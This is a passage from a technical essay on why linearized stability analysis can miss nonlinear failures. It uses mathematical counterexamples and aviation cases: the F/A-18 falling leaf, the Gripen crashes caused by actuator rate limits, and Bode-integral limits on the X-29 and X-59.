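Without the x₁² term, the exponents are −0.505 and −0.01, so both variables decay. If the system starts at x₁ = x₂ = 0.001, the linearized equations give a value of x₂ below 10⁻¹³ at t = 2,575, while the true value is above 10⁵⁰.

The bracket in the second equation alternates between growth and decay, in cycles that each last about 535 times as long as the one before. In the linear model, x₂ shrinks more in each decay phase than it grows in the next growth phase. The x₁² term is tiny but far larger than what the linear decay would have left of x₂, and the growth phase then multiplies it.

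*Invariance of Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension for regular and irregular linearizations* (2014) explains that the sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent determines stability when the linearization is "regular", a technical condition from Lyapunov on how the exponents relate to the growth of volumes. Constant and periodic Jacobians always meet this condition. Otherwise, an engineer has to establish regularity separately or bound the nonlinear remainder.

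### Contraction analysis

If the Jacobian J is stable at one state, the Lyapunov equation provides a matrix P there, and with it a way of measuring length (a metric) in which the linearized system shrinks every displacement. The trouble in the counterexamples is that P differs from state to state. Contraction analysis requires a single P for all of them:

J(x)ᵀP + PJ(x) ≤ −2βP at every state x, for some β > 0

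The inequality means that the left side minus the right has no positive eigenvalue. If it holds, the distance between any two trajectories, measured with P, shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵝᵗ. If the system also has an equilibrium, every trajectory converges to it. Llibre and Zhang note that Hartman proved a version for ordinary distance in 1961. More general versions let P vary with the state and add a term for its rate of change.

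The proof doesn't require a bound on the remainder because the difference between the velocities at two states p and q is exactly J̄(p − q), where J̄ is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line between them. If every matrix on the line satisfies the contraction inequality, so does their average. However, matrices with only stable eigenvalues can have an average with an unstable one. For example, [[−1, 4], [0, −1]] and [[−1, 0], [4, −1]] have only the eigenvalue −1, but their average, [[−1, 2], [2, −1]], has an eigenvalue of +1.

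In the system of Cima and co-authors, the step that fails is the choice of a common P. Consider states with y = z = 0, and a small displacement with components u in x and v in y. It obeys u' = −u and v' = −v − 2xu. Measure its squared length as au² + v², where the weight a is ours to choose. This changes at the rate

−2(au² + 2xuv + v²)

which is negative for every displacement only if a > x². A weight of 100 works as long as x stays between −10 and 10, and a larger weight works further out, but no single weight works everywhere. Adding a uv term to the squared length doesn't help, because it only tightens the limit on x.

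Safe systems often fail the contraction test. The damped pendulum's Jacobian has a positive eigenvalue at every angle beyond 90 degrees from the bottom, so no P can satisfy the inequality there. The energy proof, however, covers releases from rest up to 180 degrees. An engineer can apply the contraction test to a smaller region, but then has to show separately that trajectories stay inside it.

### How contrived the counterexamples are

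Mathematicians designed these systems to disprove conjectures, and large classes of ordinary systems cannot fail in this way. Castañeda and Rebollo-Perdomo list two such classes, for which the Markus–Yamabe conjecture holds in every dimension. In triangular systems, the variables can be ordered so that each one depends only on itself and those before it. In gradient systems, the state always moves in the direction in which some fixed function decreases fastest. The Jacobian of a gradient system is symmetric, so negative eigenvalues are enough to make ordinary distances between trajectories shrink.

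Small changes to the coefficients can also make some counterexamples lose their stable eigenvalues. Cima, Gasull and Mañosas proved that a polynomial system keeps its stable eigenvalues under all such changes only if its highest-degree terms alone have a stable Jacobian at every state except 0. They asked whether the conjecture holds for systems that pass this stricter test. Both the 1997 system and the one with the stable circle fail it because they have degree five but no fifth-degree term in their third equation, so neither settles the question.

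This fragility gives engineers little reassurance, though, because it concerns states arbitrarily far away, and real machines operate in a bounded range. Castañeda and Rebollo-Perdomo's stable circle persists under small changes to the equations, and within any bounded region the eigenvalues also stay negative if the changes are small enough. So every system close enough to theirs passes the local test throughout a region that contains the circle, and still oscillates there.

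Switching between controllers makes failure easier. Llibre and Zhang join two stable linear systems in the plane along the line x = 0, where the velocity jumps. Without damping, a trajectory that starts at height 2 on the line crosses it next at −2, then at 4, −4, 6 and so on. With slight damping, both systems are stable, but the trajectory still spirals outward until the damping balances this growth, and it never settles at the equilibrium. This can't happen in the plane if the velocities match at the line, but with three variables, joining two stable systems can make the equilibrium itself unstable even when the velocities match.

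Hidden oscillations can occur in a system with just one stable equilibrium, even if it is not a counterexample to these conjectures, and Kuznetsov and Leonov describe several in real devices. In 1956 M. Kapranov estimated the stable operating range of phase-locked loops, circuits that synchronize one signal with another, assuming that any oscillation would start from an unstable equilibrium. In 1961 N. Gubar' showed that hidden oscillations were possible in the same models. Engineers usually linearize at equilibria, such as an aircraft's trim points, and rarely at every state, so their test is weaker than the one the counterexamples pass.

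## The F/A-18 falling leaf: a loss of control that linear margins did not predict

The F/A-18 Hornet, a twin-engine fighter, entered service with the US Navy in 1983 after extensive linear analysis at its trim points. The engineers found no sign of the falling leaf, an uncontrolled motion that later destroyed eighteen Hornets. According to Boeing's *Upgraded F/A-18 Flight-Control Software Leads to Mishap Reduction* (2003), the motion typically starts after slow, nose-high maneuvering. The aircraft stops responding to the pilot's controls and rocks rapidly from side to side as it falls.

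### The motion and the crashes

The angle of attack measures how far an aircraft's nose points above its direction of travel. Mitchell (2004), a test pilot, reports in a thesis on the F/A-18's control software that this angle swings between about −10 and 70 degrees during a falling leaf, in cycles of four to six seconds. The nose can also swing sideways at 60 degrees per second or more, and the crew feel a sideways force of up to one and a half times gravity. The aircraft typically loses 12,000 feet before it recovers, and sometimes 24,000.

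Chakraborty and colleagues trace the motion to sideslip. At a high angle of attack, sideslip rolls the aircraft much more strongly than usual, and the nose no longer tends to swing back into line. The aircraft then rolls and yaws together, first one way and then the other.

Rolling and yawing in phase keeps the nose up. In Chakraborty and colleagues' equations, the pitch acceleration includes a term of about 0.97pr, where p is the roll rate and r the yaw rate. Because p and r change sign together, their product stays positive and pushes the nose up during both halves of the swing. In straight flight both rates are zero, so the term's first derivatives are also zero and a linearization there omits it. At 120 degrees per second of roll and 50 of yaw, which a falling leaf easily reaches, the term accelerates the nose upward at about 100 degrees per second squared. The aerodynamic forces that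 should bring the nose down are too weak to counteract it.

By Mitchell's count, twenty Hornets had crashed after going out of control by 2004, eighteen of them in a falling leaf. Hanley, Dunaway and Lawson (2000) reported that loss of control had caused about 20% of all Hornet losses. The Navy expected to lose ten more aircraft, at $40 million each, if it changed nothing.

For almost twenty years, the recovery procedure in the pilots' manual was to push the stick fully forward. Engineers had derived it from simulation and never tried it in flight. When test pilots tried it in 1999, it made the loss of control worse. The Navy then told pilots to let go of the controls and wait, but seven more Hornets crashed in falling leaves from 2000 onward.

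### Feeding back sideslip

The old controller moved the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, in response to roll rate. It moved the rudders in response to yaw rate and sideways acceleration. The new controller also moves the ailerons in response to sideslip and its rate of change, which damps the sideslip before it can drive the roll. The Hornet has no sideslip sensor, so the software estimates both quantities from other measurements. The software also estimates the angle of attack above about 33 degrees, because the probes work only up to 35 degrees.

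Chakraborty and colleagues date the redesign to 2001, but Mitchell traces it to 1990, when the manufacturer proposed both kinds of feedback. Pilots worried that the change would make the aircraft less agile, and in 1993 the Navy withheld its support and put the money into a successor, the Super Hornet. The Super Hornet got the new feedback first, and engineers then adapted it for the older aircraft. Sohl (2004), in *F/A-18A/B/C/D Flight Control Computer Software Upgrade*, puts the upgrade's cost at $15 million, less than half the price of one lost Hornet. The upgrade reached the fleet in June 2003.

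The gap in the original analysis can therefore explain why the Hornet entered service with this problem, but not why Hornets kept crashing because of it after 1990. Eight of the eighteen falling-leaf losses came in 1999 or later, years after a fix had been worked out on paper.

Test pilots made 68 flights with the upgraded software between May 2002 and April 2003. They performed about 400 rolls, 48 spins and 63 tailslides, in which the aircraft climbs until it stops and then slides backward. The software suppressed the falling leaf throughout. The pilots' earlier worry also proved wrong, because at an angle of attack of 40 degrees, where the Hornet could barely roll with the old software, it now rolled at 15 to 25 degrees per second.

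### What the margins measured

In *Nonlinear Region of Attraction Analysis for Flight Control Verification and Validation*, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2010) describe the usual way to check a flight controller. Engineers linearize the aircraft's equations of motion at many trim points and calculate stability margins at each one. They then run Monte Carlo simulations of the full nonlinear equations from randomly chosen starting conditions to look for behavior that the linear models can't show. Certification usually involves no mathematical analysis of the nonlinear equations, so a dangerous motion can go unnoticed if the simulations miss it.

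The two classic stability margins are the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response can grow before the loop becomes unstable, expressed in decibels (dB), where 6 dB is a factor of two. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can have before it becomes unstable, expressed as an angle, where 360 degrees is one full cycle of an oscillation. Certification typically requires a gain margin of at least 6 dB and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees.

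Chakraborty and colleagues calculated these margins for both controllers at eight trim points. All eight have a speed of 350 feet per second and an altitude of 25,000 feet, with bank angles of 0, 10, 25 or 35 degrees and a sideslip of 0 or 10 degrees. The margins were worst at a bank of 35 degrees with 10 degrees of sideslip:

| Control surface | Gain margin, old | Gain margin, new | Phase margin, old | Phase margin, new |
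|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ailerons | 43.4 dB | 37.1 dB | unlimited | 93.6° |
| Rudders | 21.8 dB | 21.7 dB | 69.5° | 70.8° |
| Stabilators (horizontal tail) | unlimited | unlimited | 90.4° | 90.4° |

Both controllers easily pass the linear margin tests. With either one, the rudder response can grow about twelvefold before the linear model becomes unstable, and the aileron margins are better for the controller that lost control of the aircraft.

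A margin can be large and correct even when the safe region is small, because the margin doesn't measure how far the state can safely move from the trim point. In the earlier example x' = −x + kx², every margin depends only on the −1, but the safe region ends at 1/k. The Hornet's trim points are at angles of attack between 15 and 21 degrees, far from the 70 degrees of a falling leaf.

The linear method may be only partly to blame. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a poor aerodynamic model wasn't the cause, since their own nonlinear simulation reproduces the falling leaf. But they built it from 1990s flight data on a NASA research F/A-18, so it can't show what engineers could have simulated around 1980. They also set the control inputs to zero, so the simulation shows the falling leaf in the bare aircraft, not under the old controller. *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the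 Falling-Leaf Mode*, the journal version by Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, acknowledges that other researchers often attribute the failure to the difficulty of modeling the aerodynamics.

### Errors that couple the controls

The classic margins measure how much error one control channel can tolerate when the other two are exactly right. A falling leaf couples roll, yaw and pitch, so a test that also couples the errors across channels might reveal more.

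µ analysis does this while still using only the linear model. Let u be the list of aileron, rudder and stabilator commands, and suppose that the aircraft responds as though it had received (I + Δ)u. Here I is the identity matrix and Δ is an unknown error, whose size is the largest factor by which it can amplify a command. At each frequency, µ is one divided by the size of the smallest Δ that would let an oscillation continue without dying out. A peak µ of 2 therefore means that a 50% error could make the loop unstable, and lower values are better.

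If Δ is diagonal, each channel has its own separate error, whereas if Δ is a full matrix, part of an aileron command can also act like a rudder command. The results below give the worst case over the four trim points in each group.

| Errors allowed | Trim points | Peak µ, old | Peak µ, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate in each channel | no sideslip | 1.030 | 1.150 |
| Separate in each channel | 10° sideslip | 1.894 | 1.816 |
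| Coupled across channels | no sideslip | 1.846 | 1.220 |
| Coupled across channels | 10° sideslip | 3.075 | 2.032 |

The two controllers are almost equally robust when the errors are separate. When the errors are coupled and the aircraft is in sideslip, a 33% error can destabilize the aircraft under the old controller, while the new one tolerates any error below 49%. The old controller's µ also peaks at about 1 radian per second, close to the 0.9 radians per second at which a slow falling leaf oscillates. In another linear test, Chakraborty and colleagues disturbed the ailerons and rudders while varying the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 10%. At the trim points with sideslip, the worst-case gain from the disturbance to the sideslip angle was 2.41 under the old controller and 0.75 under the new one.

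So better linear tools could detect part of the problem, and Chakraborty and colleagues recommend adding them to the standard checks. But they chose their tests with hindsight. They analyzed banked turns because those can lead to a falling leaf, and measured sideslip because they knew that the successful fix had damped it. They also had a second controller to compare with. An engineer in 1980 who found a peak µ of 3.075 would have had to decide whether that was acceptable, and µ alone does not show how far a gust can push the aircraft before it fails to recover.

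### Sum-of-squares certificates

To measure that distance, Chakraborty and colleagues used sum-of-squares optimization, a way of searching for Lyapunov functions by computer. The method works only when the equations of motion are polynomials, so they first had to build a polynomial model of the Hornet.

They held the speed, pitch angle and heading constant. This left six variables for the aircraft (sideslip, angle of attack, bank angle and three rotation rates) and one for the controller. They linearized the equations at a steady turn with a 35-degree bank and kept the linear terms unchanged. Then they fitted second- and third-degree terms to the rest of the nonlinear model over a grid of states around this trim point.

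Next they chose a shape for the safe region. Measuring every variable from its trim value, they defined

p(x) = (sideslip/10°)² + (angle of attack/25°)² + (bank angle/25°)² + …

with similar terms for the other four variables. The states where p(x) ≤ β form an ellipsoid, and the aim is to find the largest β for which every start inside it returns to trim. Since p is quadratic, making β four times larger makes the ellipsoid only twice as wide.

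Finding a lower bound on this β requires a Lyapunov function V. The software has to prove that V falls everywhere in the set where V ≤ γ, for some constant γ, and that the ellipsoid fits inside that set. Proving both claims means showing that certain polynomials are never negative. This is hard to check in general, but a polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials.

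The earlier example x' = −x + x² is small enough to do by hand. Take V = x², which changes at the rate V' = −2x² + 2x³. This can be rewritten as

V' = −x²(1 − x²) − (x − x²)²

When x is between −1 and 1 and not zero, the first term is negative and the second can't be positive, so V falls. The bound on the remainder gave the same interval earlier, but we didn't need the bound here because the rewritten expression is exact for every x.

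For the Hornet, the software looks for a similar identity:

−V' = s(γ − V) + a sum of squares

where s is also a sum of squares. Wherever V ≤ γ, nothing on the right can be negative, so V can't rise. (A tiny extra term ensures that it actually falls.) To prove that the ellipsoid fits inside the set, the software looks for a second identity:

γ − V = t(β − p) + a sum of squares

where t is another sum of squares. Inside the ellipsoid β − p is not negative, so V can't exceed γ.

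Seiler, Balas and Packard explain in *Assessment of aircraft flight controllers using nonlinear robustness analysis techniques* how a computer finds such expressions. The computer writes a polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists products of the variables, such as 1, x, y and xy, and Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when at least one Q that produces it has no negative eigenvalues. Standard optimization software can search for such a Q, as long as the unknown numbers don't multiply each other.

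In the first identity they do, because both s and V are unknown. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore solve for them in turn. They start with the V from the linearization's Lyapunov equation, find the s that allows the largest γ, and then find the t that allows the largest β. They hold these fixed while searching for a better V, and repeat the cycle as long as β keeps growing.

They used Monte Carlo simulation to find an upper bound on β, starting the polynomial model from random points on the surface of a large ellipsoid. Whenever a trajectory diverged, they recorded its starting point and shrank the ellipsoid by a factor of 0.995 before continuing. They ran 2 million simulations per controller. The smallest ellipsoid with a diverging start on its surface gave the upper bound.

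### How large the safe regions are

| How the bound on β was found | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: V from the linearization | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Safe: best quadratic V found | 0.892 | 3.719 |
| Safe: best quartic V found | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Unsafe: smallest diverging start | 2.298 | 5.895 |

The quartic (degree-four polynomial) functions nearly settle how large the safe ellipsoid is for this model. For the old controller, the largest safe β is between 2.006 and 2.298, a difference of only 7% in the ellipsoid's width. For the new one, the difference is 17%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the new controller's safe ellipsoid must be larger, with a β at least 1.87 times as large. If a gust changes only the sideslip, the certificates cover up to about 14 degrees with the old controller and 21 with the new one.

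The certificate from the linearization is valid too, but it is much too small to be useful. For the old controller it covers only 0.7 degrees of sideslip, about a twentieth of what the quartic one covers. Its region is smaller by the same factor in all seven directions, so it contains less than a billionth of the volume that the quartic function proves safe. The linearization also gives the new controller a larger region than the old one, but this alone doesn't prove that the new controller is safer, since a lower bound can be small simply because V was a poor choice.

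The V from the linearization was a poor choice in this case. The best quadratic function has the same form, yet it widened the old controller's certified region about 13-fold. The Lyapunov equation produces a V suited to the linear model and does not account for the directions in which the nonlinear terms are dangerous. The best quadratic took about seven minutes to compute. The quartic function widened the region by another 50% but took almost eight hours.

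Seiler and colleagues repeated the comparison for a steeper turn, with a bank of 60 degrees and a speed of 250 feet per second. They scaled β differently, so the values aren't comparable with the earlier ones. But the new controller's certified β was again about twice the old one's, and the β certified from the linearization was again more than a hundred times too small.

The 21.8 dB margin gave no information about the size of the safe region. The linear certificate gave a correct estimate for the polynomial model, but one so pessimistic that it would have made almost any aircraft look fragile. The quartic functions fixed that problem, but no improvement in the margin calculation would make it measure the size of the safe region.

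### From the polynomial model to the aircraft

The certificates are proofs about a fitted model, and the error between that model and the aircraft has no proven bound. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the polynomial model with the equations it replaced at 30,000 random states inside the old controller's outer ellipsoid. The error was below 10% at 88% of those states, and at about 90% for the new controller. They describe this check as heuristic, since nobody had a rigorous way to compute such an error for a general nonlinear model. Where V falls slowly, even an error below 10% could be enough to make it rise.

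The certified regions also extend beyond the states used to fit the model. The fit covers angles of attack within 25 degrees of trim, but the certified regions extend 35 degrees from trim for the old controller and 52 for the new one. The new controller's region covers angles of attack from about −32 to 72 degrees, while the underlying aerodynamic model is valid only from 0 to 60.

The model's treatment of sideslip is a more serious weakness, because sideslip drives the falling leaf. Chakraborty and colleagues had no flight data with sideslip, so they assumed that the sideways force and the rolling and yawing moments of the basic airframe grow in proportion to it. This is a linearization at zero sideslip, inside a model meant to account for nonlinearity. They used it for sideslip angles of up to about 20 degrees without bounding the remainder.

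The analysis also starts with a disturbed aircraft and sets the pilot's command to zero, whereas real falling leaves often began while the pilot was maneuvering hard. The model omits the actuators, including the limits on how far and how fast they can move the control surfaces. Divergence in the polynomial model isn't necessarily a falling leaf, which is a sustained oscillation, but the certificates rule out both inside the safe region, since every trajectory there returns to trim. The link between a larger safe region and the end of the falling leaf is still an inference, though the flight tests support it.

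Adding detail to the model quickly makes the calculation too large. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the list z can have as many as (n + d)!/(n! d!) entries, and Q has that many rows and columns. The Hornet's quartic test involves degree six in seven variables, which gives 120 entries. Adding speed and pitch angle back would raise this to 220, and a model with 20 variables would need 1,771. Chakraborty and colleagues put the practical limit at seven to ten variables with the software of about 2010. In 2025, Li and colleagues found similar limits in newer software for neural controllers, with systems of six variables.

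The flight tests also uncovered a problem that none of these models included. In the two-seat Hornet, the sideways forces during a loss of control could move the control stick by more than an inch with nobody touching it. If the cockpit display was showing a spin warning, as it often did by mistake in a falling leaf, a movement of about 0.3 inches was enough to activate the automatic spin recovery mode. That mode switched off all feedback, including the new sideslip feedback meant to stop the motion. The engineers raised the threshold to 0.75 inches before releasing the software.

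## The JAS 39 Gripen and X-29: unstable aircraft with limited control surfaces

The actuator limits missing from the Hornet models matter most in aircraft that are unstable by design, such as the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter and the American X-29 research aircraft. Designers accept the instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downward for balance, which offsets some of the wings' lift. In an unstable aircraft, any small pitching motion grows unless a computer keeps correcting it, and the computer can do so only while the control surfaces can move as far and as fast as it commands.

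### Running out of travel

Let x be the aircraft's deviation from trim, in degrees, and u the deflection of a control surface:

x' = ax + bu

Here a is positive, so the deviation grows on its own. The feedback u = −kx changes the equation to x' = −(bk − a)x. If bk is larger than a, the linear model returns to trim from every starting point.

A real control surface can deflect only so far, so |u| can't exceed some maximum U, and the strongest possible correction is bU. Once |x| is above bU/a, the growth a|x| is larger than that correction, and no controller can bring the aircraft back.

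With a = 6 per second, which matches the X-29 at its most unstable, and an illustrative bU of 30 degrees per second, the boundary is at 30/6 = 5 degrees. Suppose bk = 12 per second. If x starts at 4.9 degrees, the surface stays at its stop for about half a second, and x falls to 0.15 degrees after one second. If x starts at 5.1 degrees, it reaches 45 degrees in the same time, while the linear model predicts 0.01 degrees.

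The linear model is exact until the surface reaches its stop, which happens here at a deviation of 2.5 degrees, so tests limited to smaller deviations would show perfect agreement. Raising the gain k makes the linear model settle faster but doesn't move the boundary, bU/a, which doesn't depend on k. A steady disturbance does move it. If a gust pushes x away from trim at 20 degrees per second, only 10 degrees per second remain for the correction, and the boundary on that side shrinks to 1.7 degrees.

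With more state variables, the same argument applies along each unstable direction. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, made this point in a 1989 lecture, published as Stein (2003). With limited control surfaces, an unstable system's region of attraction cannot include every state.

### Running out of speed

Actuators also have a maximum speed, called the rate limit. In the example above, suppose the surface starts at neutral and takes half a second to reach its stop. The deviation grows while the surface is moving, so the boundary falls from 5 degrees to 1.6.

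A rate limit also delays the response to repeated commands. If a pilot or computer commands a back-and-forth motion with amplitude A and frequency ω, the surface has to reach a speed of Aω to follow it. It can do this as long as Aω is below the rate limit R. When Aω is well above R, the surface always moves at full speed, tracing a triangular wave, and reverses only when the command crosses its position, which happens after the command itself has reversed.

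Engineers analyze this with a describing function. They feed a sine wave into the limited element, keep only the output component at the same frequency, and record its size and lag relative to the input. They can then treat the element as linear, except that its properties depend on the amplitude. If the surface otherwise follows its command exactly and Aω exceeds about 1.86R, the relative size is 4R/(πAω) and the lag is arccos(πR/(2Aω)).

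| Commanded speed, as a multiple of the rate limit | Relative size of the motion | Added lag |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 100% | 0° |
| 2 | 64% | 38° |
| 2.2 | 57% | 45° |
| 3 | 42% | 58° |
| 4 | 32% | 67° |

*Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives 45 degrees as the typical phase margin (the extra lag a control loop can tolerate) for an unstable fighter like the Gripen. A command that would require a control surface to move at 2.2 times its top speed adds that much lag by itself. The speed limit also weakens the surface's motion, but this doesn't necessarily compensate for the lag, because an unstable aircraft can also lose control if the correction is too weak. So the margin an engineer calculates from the linear model applies to gentle maneuvers, and the actual margin shrinks as the maneuvers get larger.

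*Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) uses describing functions to analyze an oscillation of the X-15 rocket plane during landing. The method ignores every frequency in the output except that of the oscillation itself, so it gives an estimate rather than a proof. It also failed to predict the hidden oscillations in the counterexample to the Kalman conjecture.

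### The two Gripen crashes

The first Gripen prototype crashed on 2 February 1989, at the end of its sixth flight. It began to swing violently from side to side as the test pilot, Lars Rådeström, came in to land, according to *The Gripen*, a history by the Swedish aviation museum Aeroseum. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project* that he escaped with a broken arm and that the chief investigator saw no sign of pilot error.

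That December, before the official findings were out, Stein cited media reports that the control laws had become unstable when the surfaces reached their rate limits. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the detailed report on the next crash by the Swedish accident investigation board (Statens haverikommission), later attributed both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

On 8 August 1993 the same pilot flew the first production Gripen at a festival in central Stockholm. He made a slow, tight left turn at an average angle of attack of 21.7 degrees, above the 20-degree limit for the display. Above 20 degrees the software switched off the automatic roll trim, as designed. The aircraft was heavier on the left, so he had to hold the stick 2 degrees to the right. He rolled out of the turn with about the same stick movement as in rehearsal, but the movement started 2 degrees further right, so the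 stick briefly reached full deflection and the aircraft rolled past level.

The pilot moved the stick left and forward to correct, and the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. The aircraft then responded later and later in roll and pitch. This produced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot keeps an aircraft swinging by reacting to responses that differ from what he expects. The board noted that a pilot can't stop such an oscillation by willpower and can only let go of the stick.

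After two swings the pilot pulled the stick back hard. Because of the delays, the stabilizing software was moving the surfaces the same way at that moment, and the nose shot up. Stopping it required the surfaces to move first faster and then further than they could. The aircraft went out of control about 2.5 seconds after he began to roll out, then stalled too low to recover. He ejected unhurt. About fifteen people reported injuries, mostly minor.

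Statens haverikommission found that the control system had worked as designed. The flaw was in the design, which every Gripen shared. The system let the pilot command more than the control surfaces could deliver. A warning was supposed to alert him when the surfaces reached their rate limit, but it came about two seconds late, after he had lost control. Engineers had added one second of delay to all warnings to reduce false alarms. The aircraft's high angle of attack contributed to the crash, but investigators later reproduced the loss of control in simulation at angles well below 20 degrees.

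### Why testing missed the problem

While testing an earlier version of the software in a simulator, an engineer had made the aircraft stall with a few full stick movements. A test pilot repeated this with more difficulty and judged the margin sufficient. The staff closed the engineer's report by ticking "No action". A review group argued that such movements were a poor measure of how the aircraft would behave during a precise flying task. The board considered the judgement reasonable, but said that what Saab knew about rate limits should have led to a deeper analysis. In Saab's landing simulations, pilots could barely keep control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time at their rate limit.

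Pilots also flew more gently in the simulator. Saab had measured how much three test pilots moved the stick during landings in similar turbulence:

| Pilot | Stick activity in flight | Stick activity in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 24 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 |

In a purely linear system, the stability margin is the same for large and small commands. With rate-limited control surfaces, however, gentle flying can make the margin look larger than it will be in real use.

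### What Saab changed

Sweden grounded the Gripen immediately after the second crash. A group from Saab and the defence procurement agency proposed softening the aircraft's response, removing the warning delay, restricting flight until further tests, and tightening the validation rules.

Saab's engineers also worked on the rate limit itself. Rundqwist and colleagues describe software limiters that slow the commands before they reach the hydraulic actuators, so that the actuators don't hit their own limits. An ordinary software limiter would cause the same lag, so theirs also compensates for it. The patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system* describes one such limiter, which filters the difference between the limited and unlimited signals and subtracts the result from the incoming command. This reduces that difference, so the surface can reverse sooner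 when the pilot reverses the stick. In simulations described in *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005), compensated limiters recovered much of the lost phase, with only a small, temporary offset in the surface's position.

French engineers working on the Rafale fighter took a stricter approach, which they described to the Swedish investigators. They recorded pilots' stick movements in a simulator and replayed them automatically at conditions throughout the flight envelope. Wherever a surface came close to a physical limit, they restricted the pilot's command in software. This always left the stabilizing system enough control, even if it meant ignoring the pilot's input, and the engineers accepted the loss of peak performance.

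### Bode's integral and the X-29

Even if the control surfaces could move without limit, feedback could not make an unstable aircraft arbitrarily robust. This restriction follows from the linear model alone.

The sensitivity |S(ω)| is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω. Feedback reduces the effect when this factor is below 1 and amplifies it when the factor is above 1. The highest value, Mₛ, also measures how fragile the loop is, because 1/Mₛ is the shortest distance between the loop's curve and the critical point on the Nyquist plot, which engineers use to judge stability.

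Hendrik Bode's sensitivity integral, in its version for a system with one unstable motion that grows at rate p, is

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = πp

where ω runs from zero to infinity. The formula holds for every stabilizing controller whose response fades fast enough at high frequencies. For a stable system the right side is zero, so reducing sensitivity at some frequencies has to increase it at others. An unstable system has to accept an additional πp. Stein compared this quantity to dirt, which an engineer can move from one place to another but never get rid of.

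In theory, the engineer could spread the dirt thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. But real hardware responds predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth, Ωₐ. He assumed that the sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the highest frequency at which the aircraft needs good performance. It then stays at its peak until Ωₐ and equals 1 beyond that. Integrating this shape gives

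Ω₁(ln Mₛ − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln Mₛ = πp

and therefore

Mₛ = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]

For the X-29, Stein used p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, all in radians per second, which gives a peak of about 1.7. A peak of Mₛ guarantees a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2Mₛ)), or about 34 degrees here. The military required 45 degrees. Guaranteeing that margin would require a peak of 1.31 or lower, and therefore an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second. Setting Ω₁ to zero, which means giving up good performance at all frequencies, would lower the peak only to 1.6.

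Several design teams worked on the X-29 with advanced software and argued for years about why none of them could meet the requirement. The aircraft eventually flew with a special exemption. According to Stein, a short calculation at the start would have shown the teams that the requirement was barely attainable, if at all. He suggested that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times p.

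### Where the 40 came from

The integral is exact for the linear model, but Stein's estimate depends heavily on Ωₐ. He chose 40 because he thought the airframe began to flex at about that frequency and the flight computer could not reliably handle faster signals. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this against NASA's detailed linear models. He found that 40 was appropriate but that Stein's reasons were wrong. The airframe started to flex at about 70, and the computer was fast enough.

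The bottleneck was the actuator, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second. The control software used a lead filter to offset part of this lag. In one of the X-29's backup modes, Grauer estimated an available bandwidth of about 25 for the actuator and basic controller. It fell to 16 when he included the sensor and the filters that suppress vibration, and rose to 40 when he added the lead filter. The integral had the same value in all three cases, as Bode's theorem requires.

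Ωₐ depends on the controller as well as the hardware, so it is hard to choose before the controller exists. Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware. With the actuator's value of 20, the predicted peak would have been 3.0 instead of Stein's 1.7. Grauer considers the higher figure too pessimistic. However, when he fitted the formula to six models of the X-29 at different flight conditions, he got values of Ωₐ from about 17 to 30. Extended to p = 6, his curves give peaks of 2.1 to 3.2, all worse than Stein's.

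### The X-59

Grauer then applied this curve-fitting method to the X-59, a NASA aircraft designed to fly supersonically with a quieter sonic boom. Engineers had linearized its simulation at 1,303 operating points, and he used 203 of them, including those where the aircraft was most unstable in pitch. At worst, the instability grows at a rate of about 3.1 per second, roughly half the X-29's rate. But the X-59's airframe starts to flex at around 33 radians per second, about half the frequency at which the X-29's does, and this is too low to allow the lead filter that helped the X-29.

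The available bandwidth Ωₐ estimated from the hardware alone was 25, which made the X-59 look more robust than the detailed models did. Grauer's fitted curves gave values between about 14 and 23, and at many of the operating points the peak sensitivity was too high to guarantee the traditional margins. The margins he calculated directly were still acceptable, because the peak gives only a lower limit on them and NASA had adopted lower requirements suited to this aircraft. Grauer concluded that Stein's method is useful for understanding the trade-offs but too imprecise for design, and he still prefers detailed margin calculations and simulations.

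### Trading sensitivity against saturation

A controller with a high peak sensitivity also reaches its rate limits sooner. Stein simulated a controller like the X-29's with a rate limit added. After small commands, the aircraft overshot its target by about 100%, as the high sensitivity would suggest. These large swings require fast surface movements, so larger commands drove the surface to its rate limit. Commands only slightly larger than those that reached the limit made the simulated aircraft diverge.

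A designer can reduce the demand on the surfaces by assuming a lower available bandwidth, but by Bode's integral, this raises the peak. Stein estimated that the Gripen was about half as unstable as the X-29. With the illustrative values p = 3 and Ω₁ = 3, halving the available bandwidth from 40 to 20 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.86. Because of this tradeoff, Stein expected the redesign after the first Gripen crash to bring only limited improvement.

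Phase compensation avoids part of this trade-off. It has no effect until the limiter saturates, so it doesn't change how the controller responds to small commands. But it doesn't let the control surfaces move farther or faster, so an aircraft that has passed the bU/a boundary still cannot recover.

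## Reachable sets for vehicles and neural controllers: treating linearization error as a disturbance

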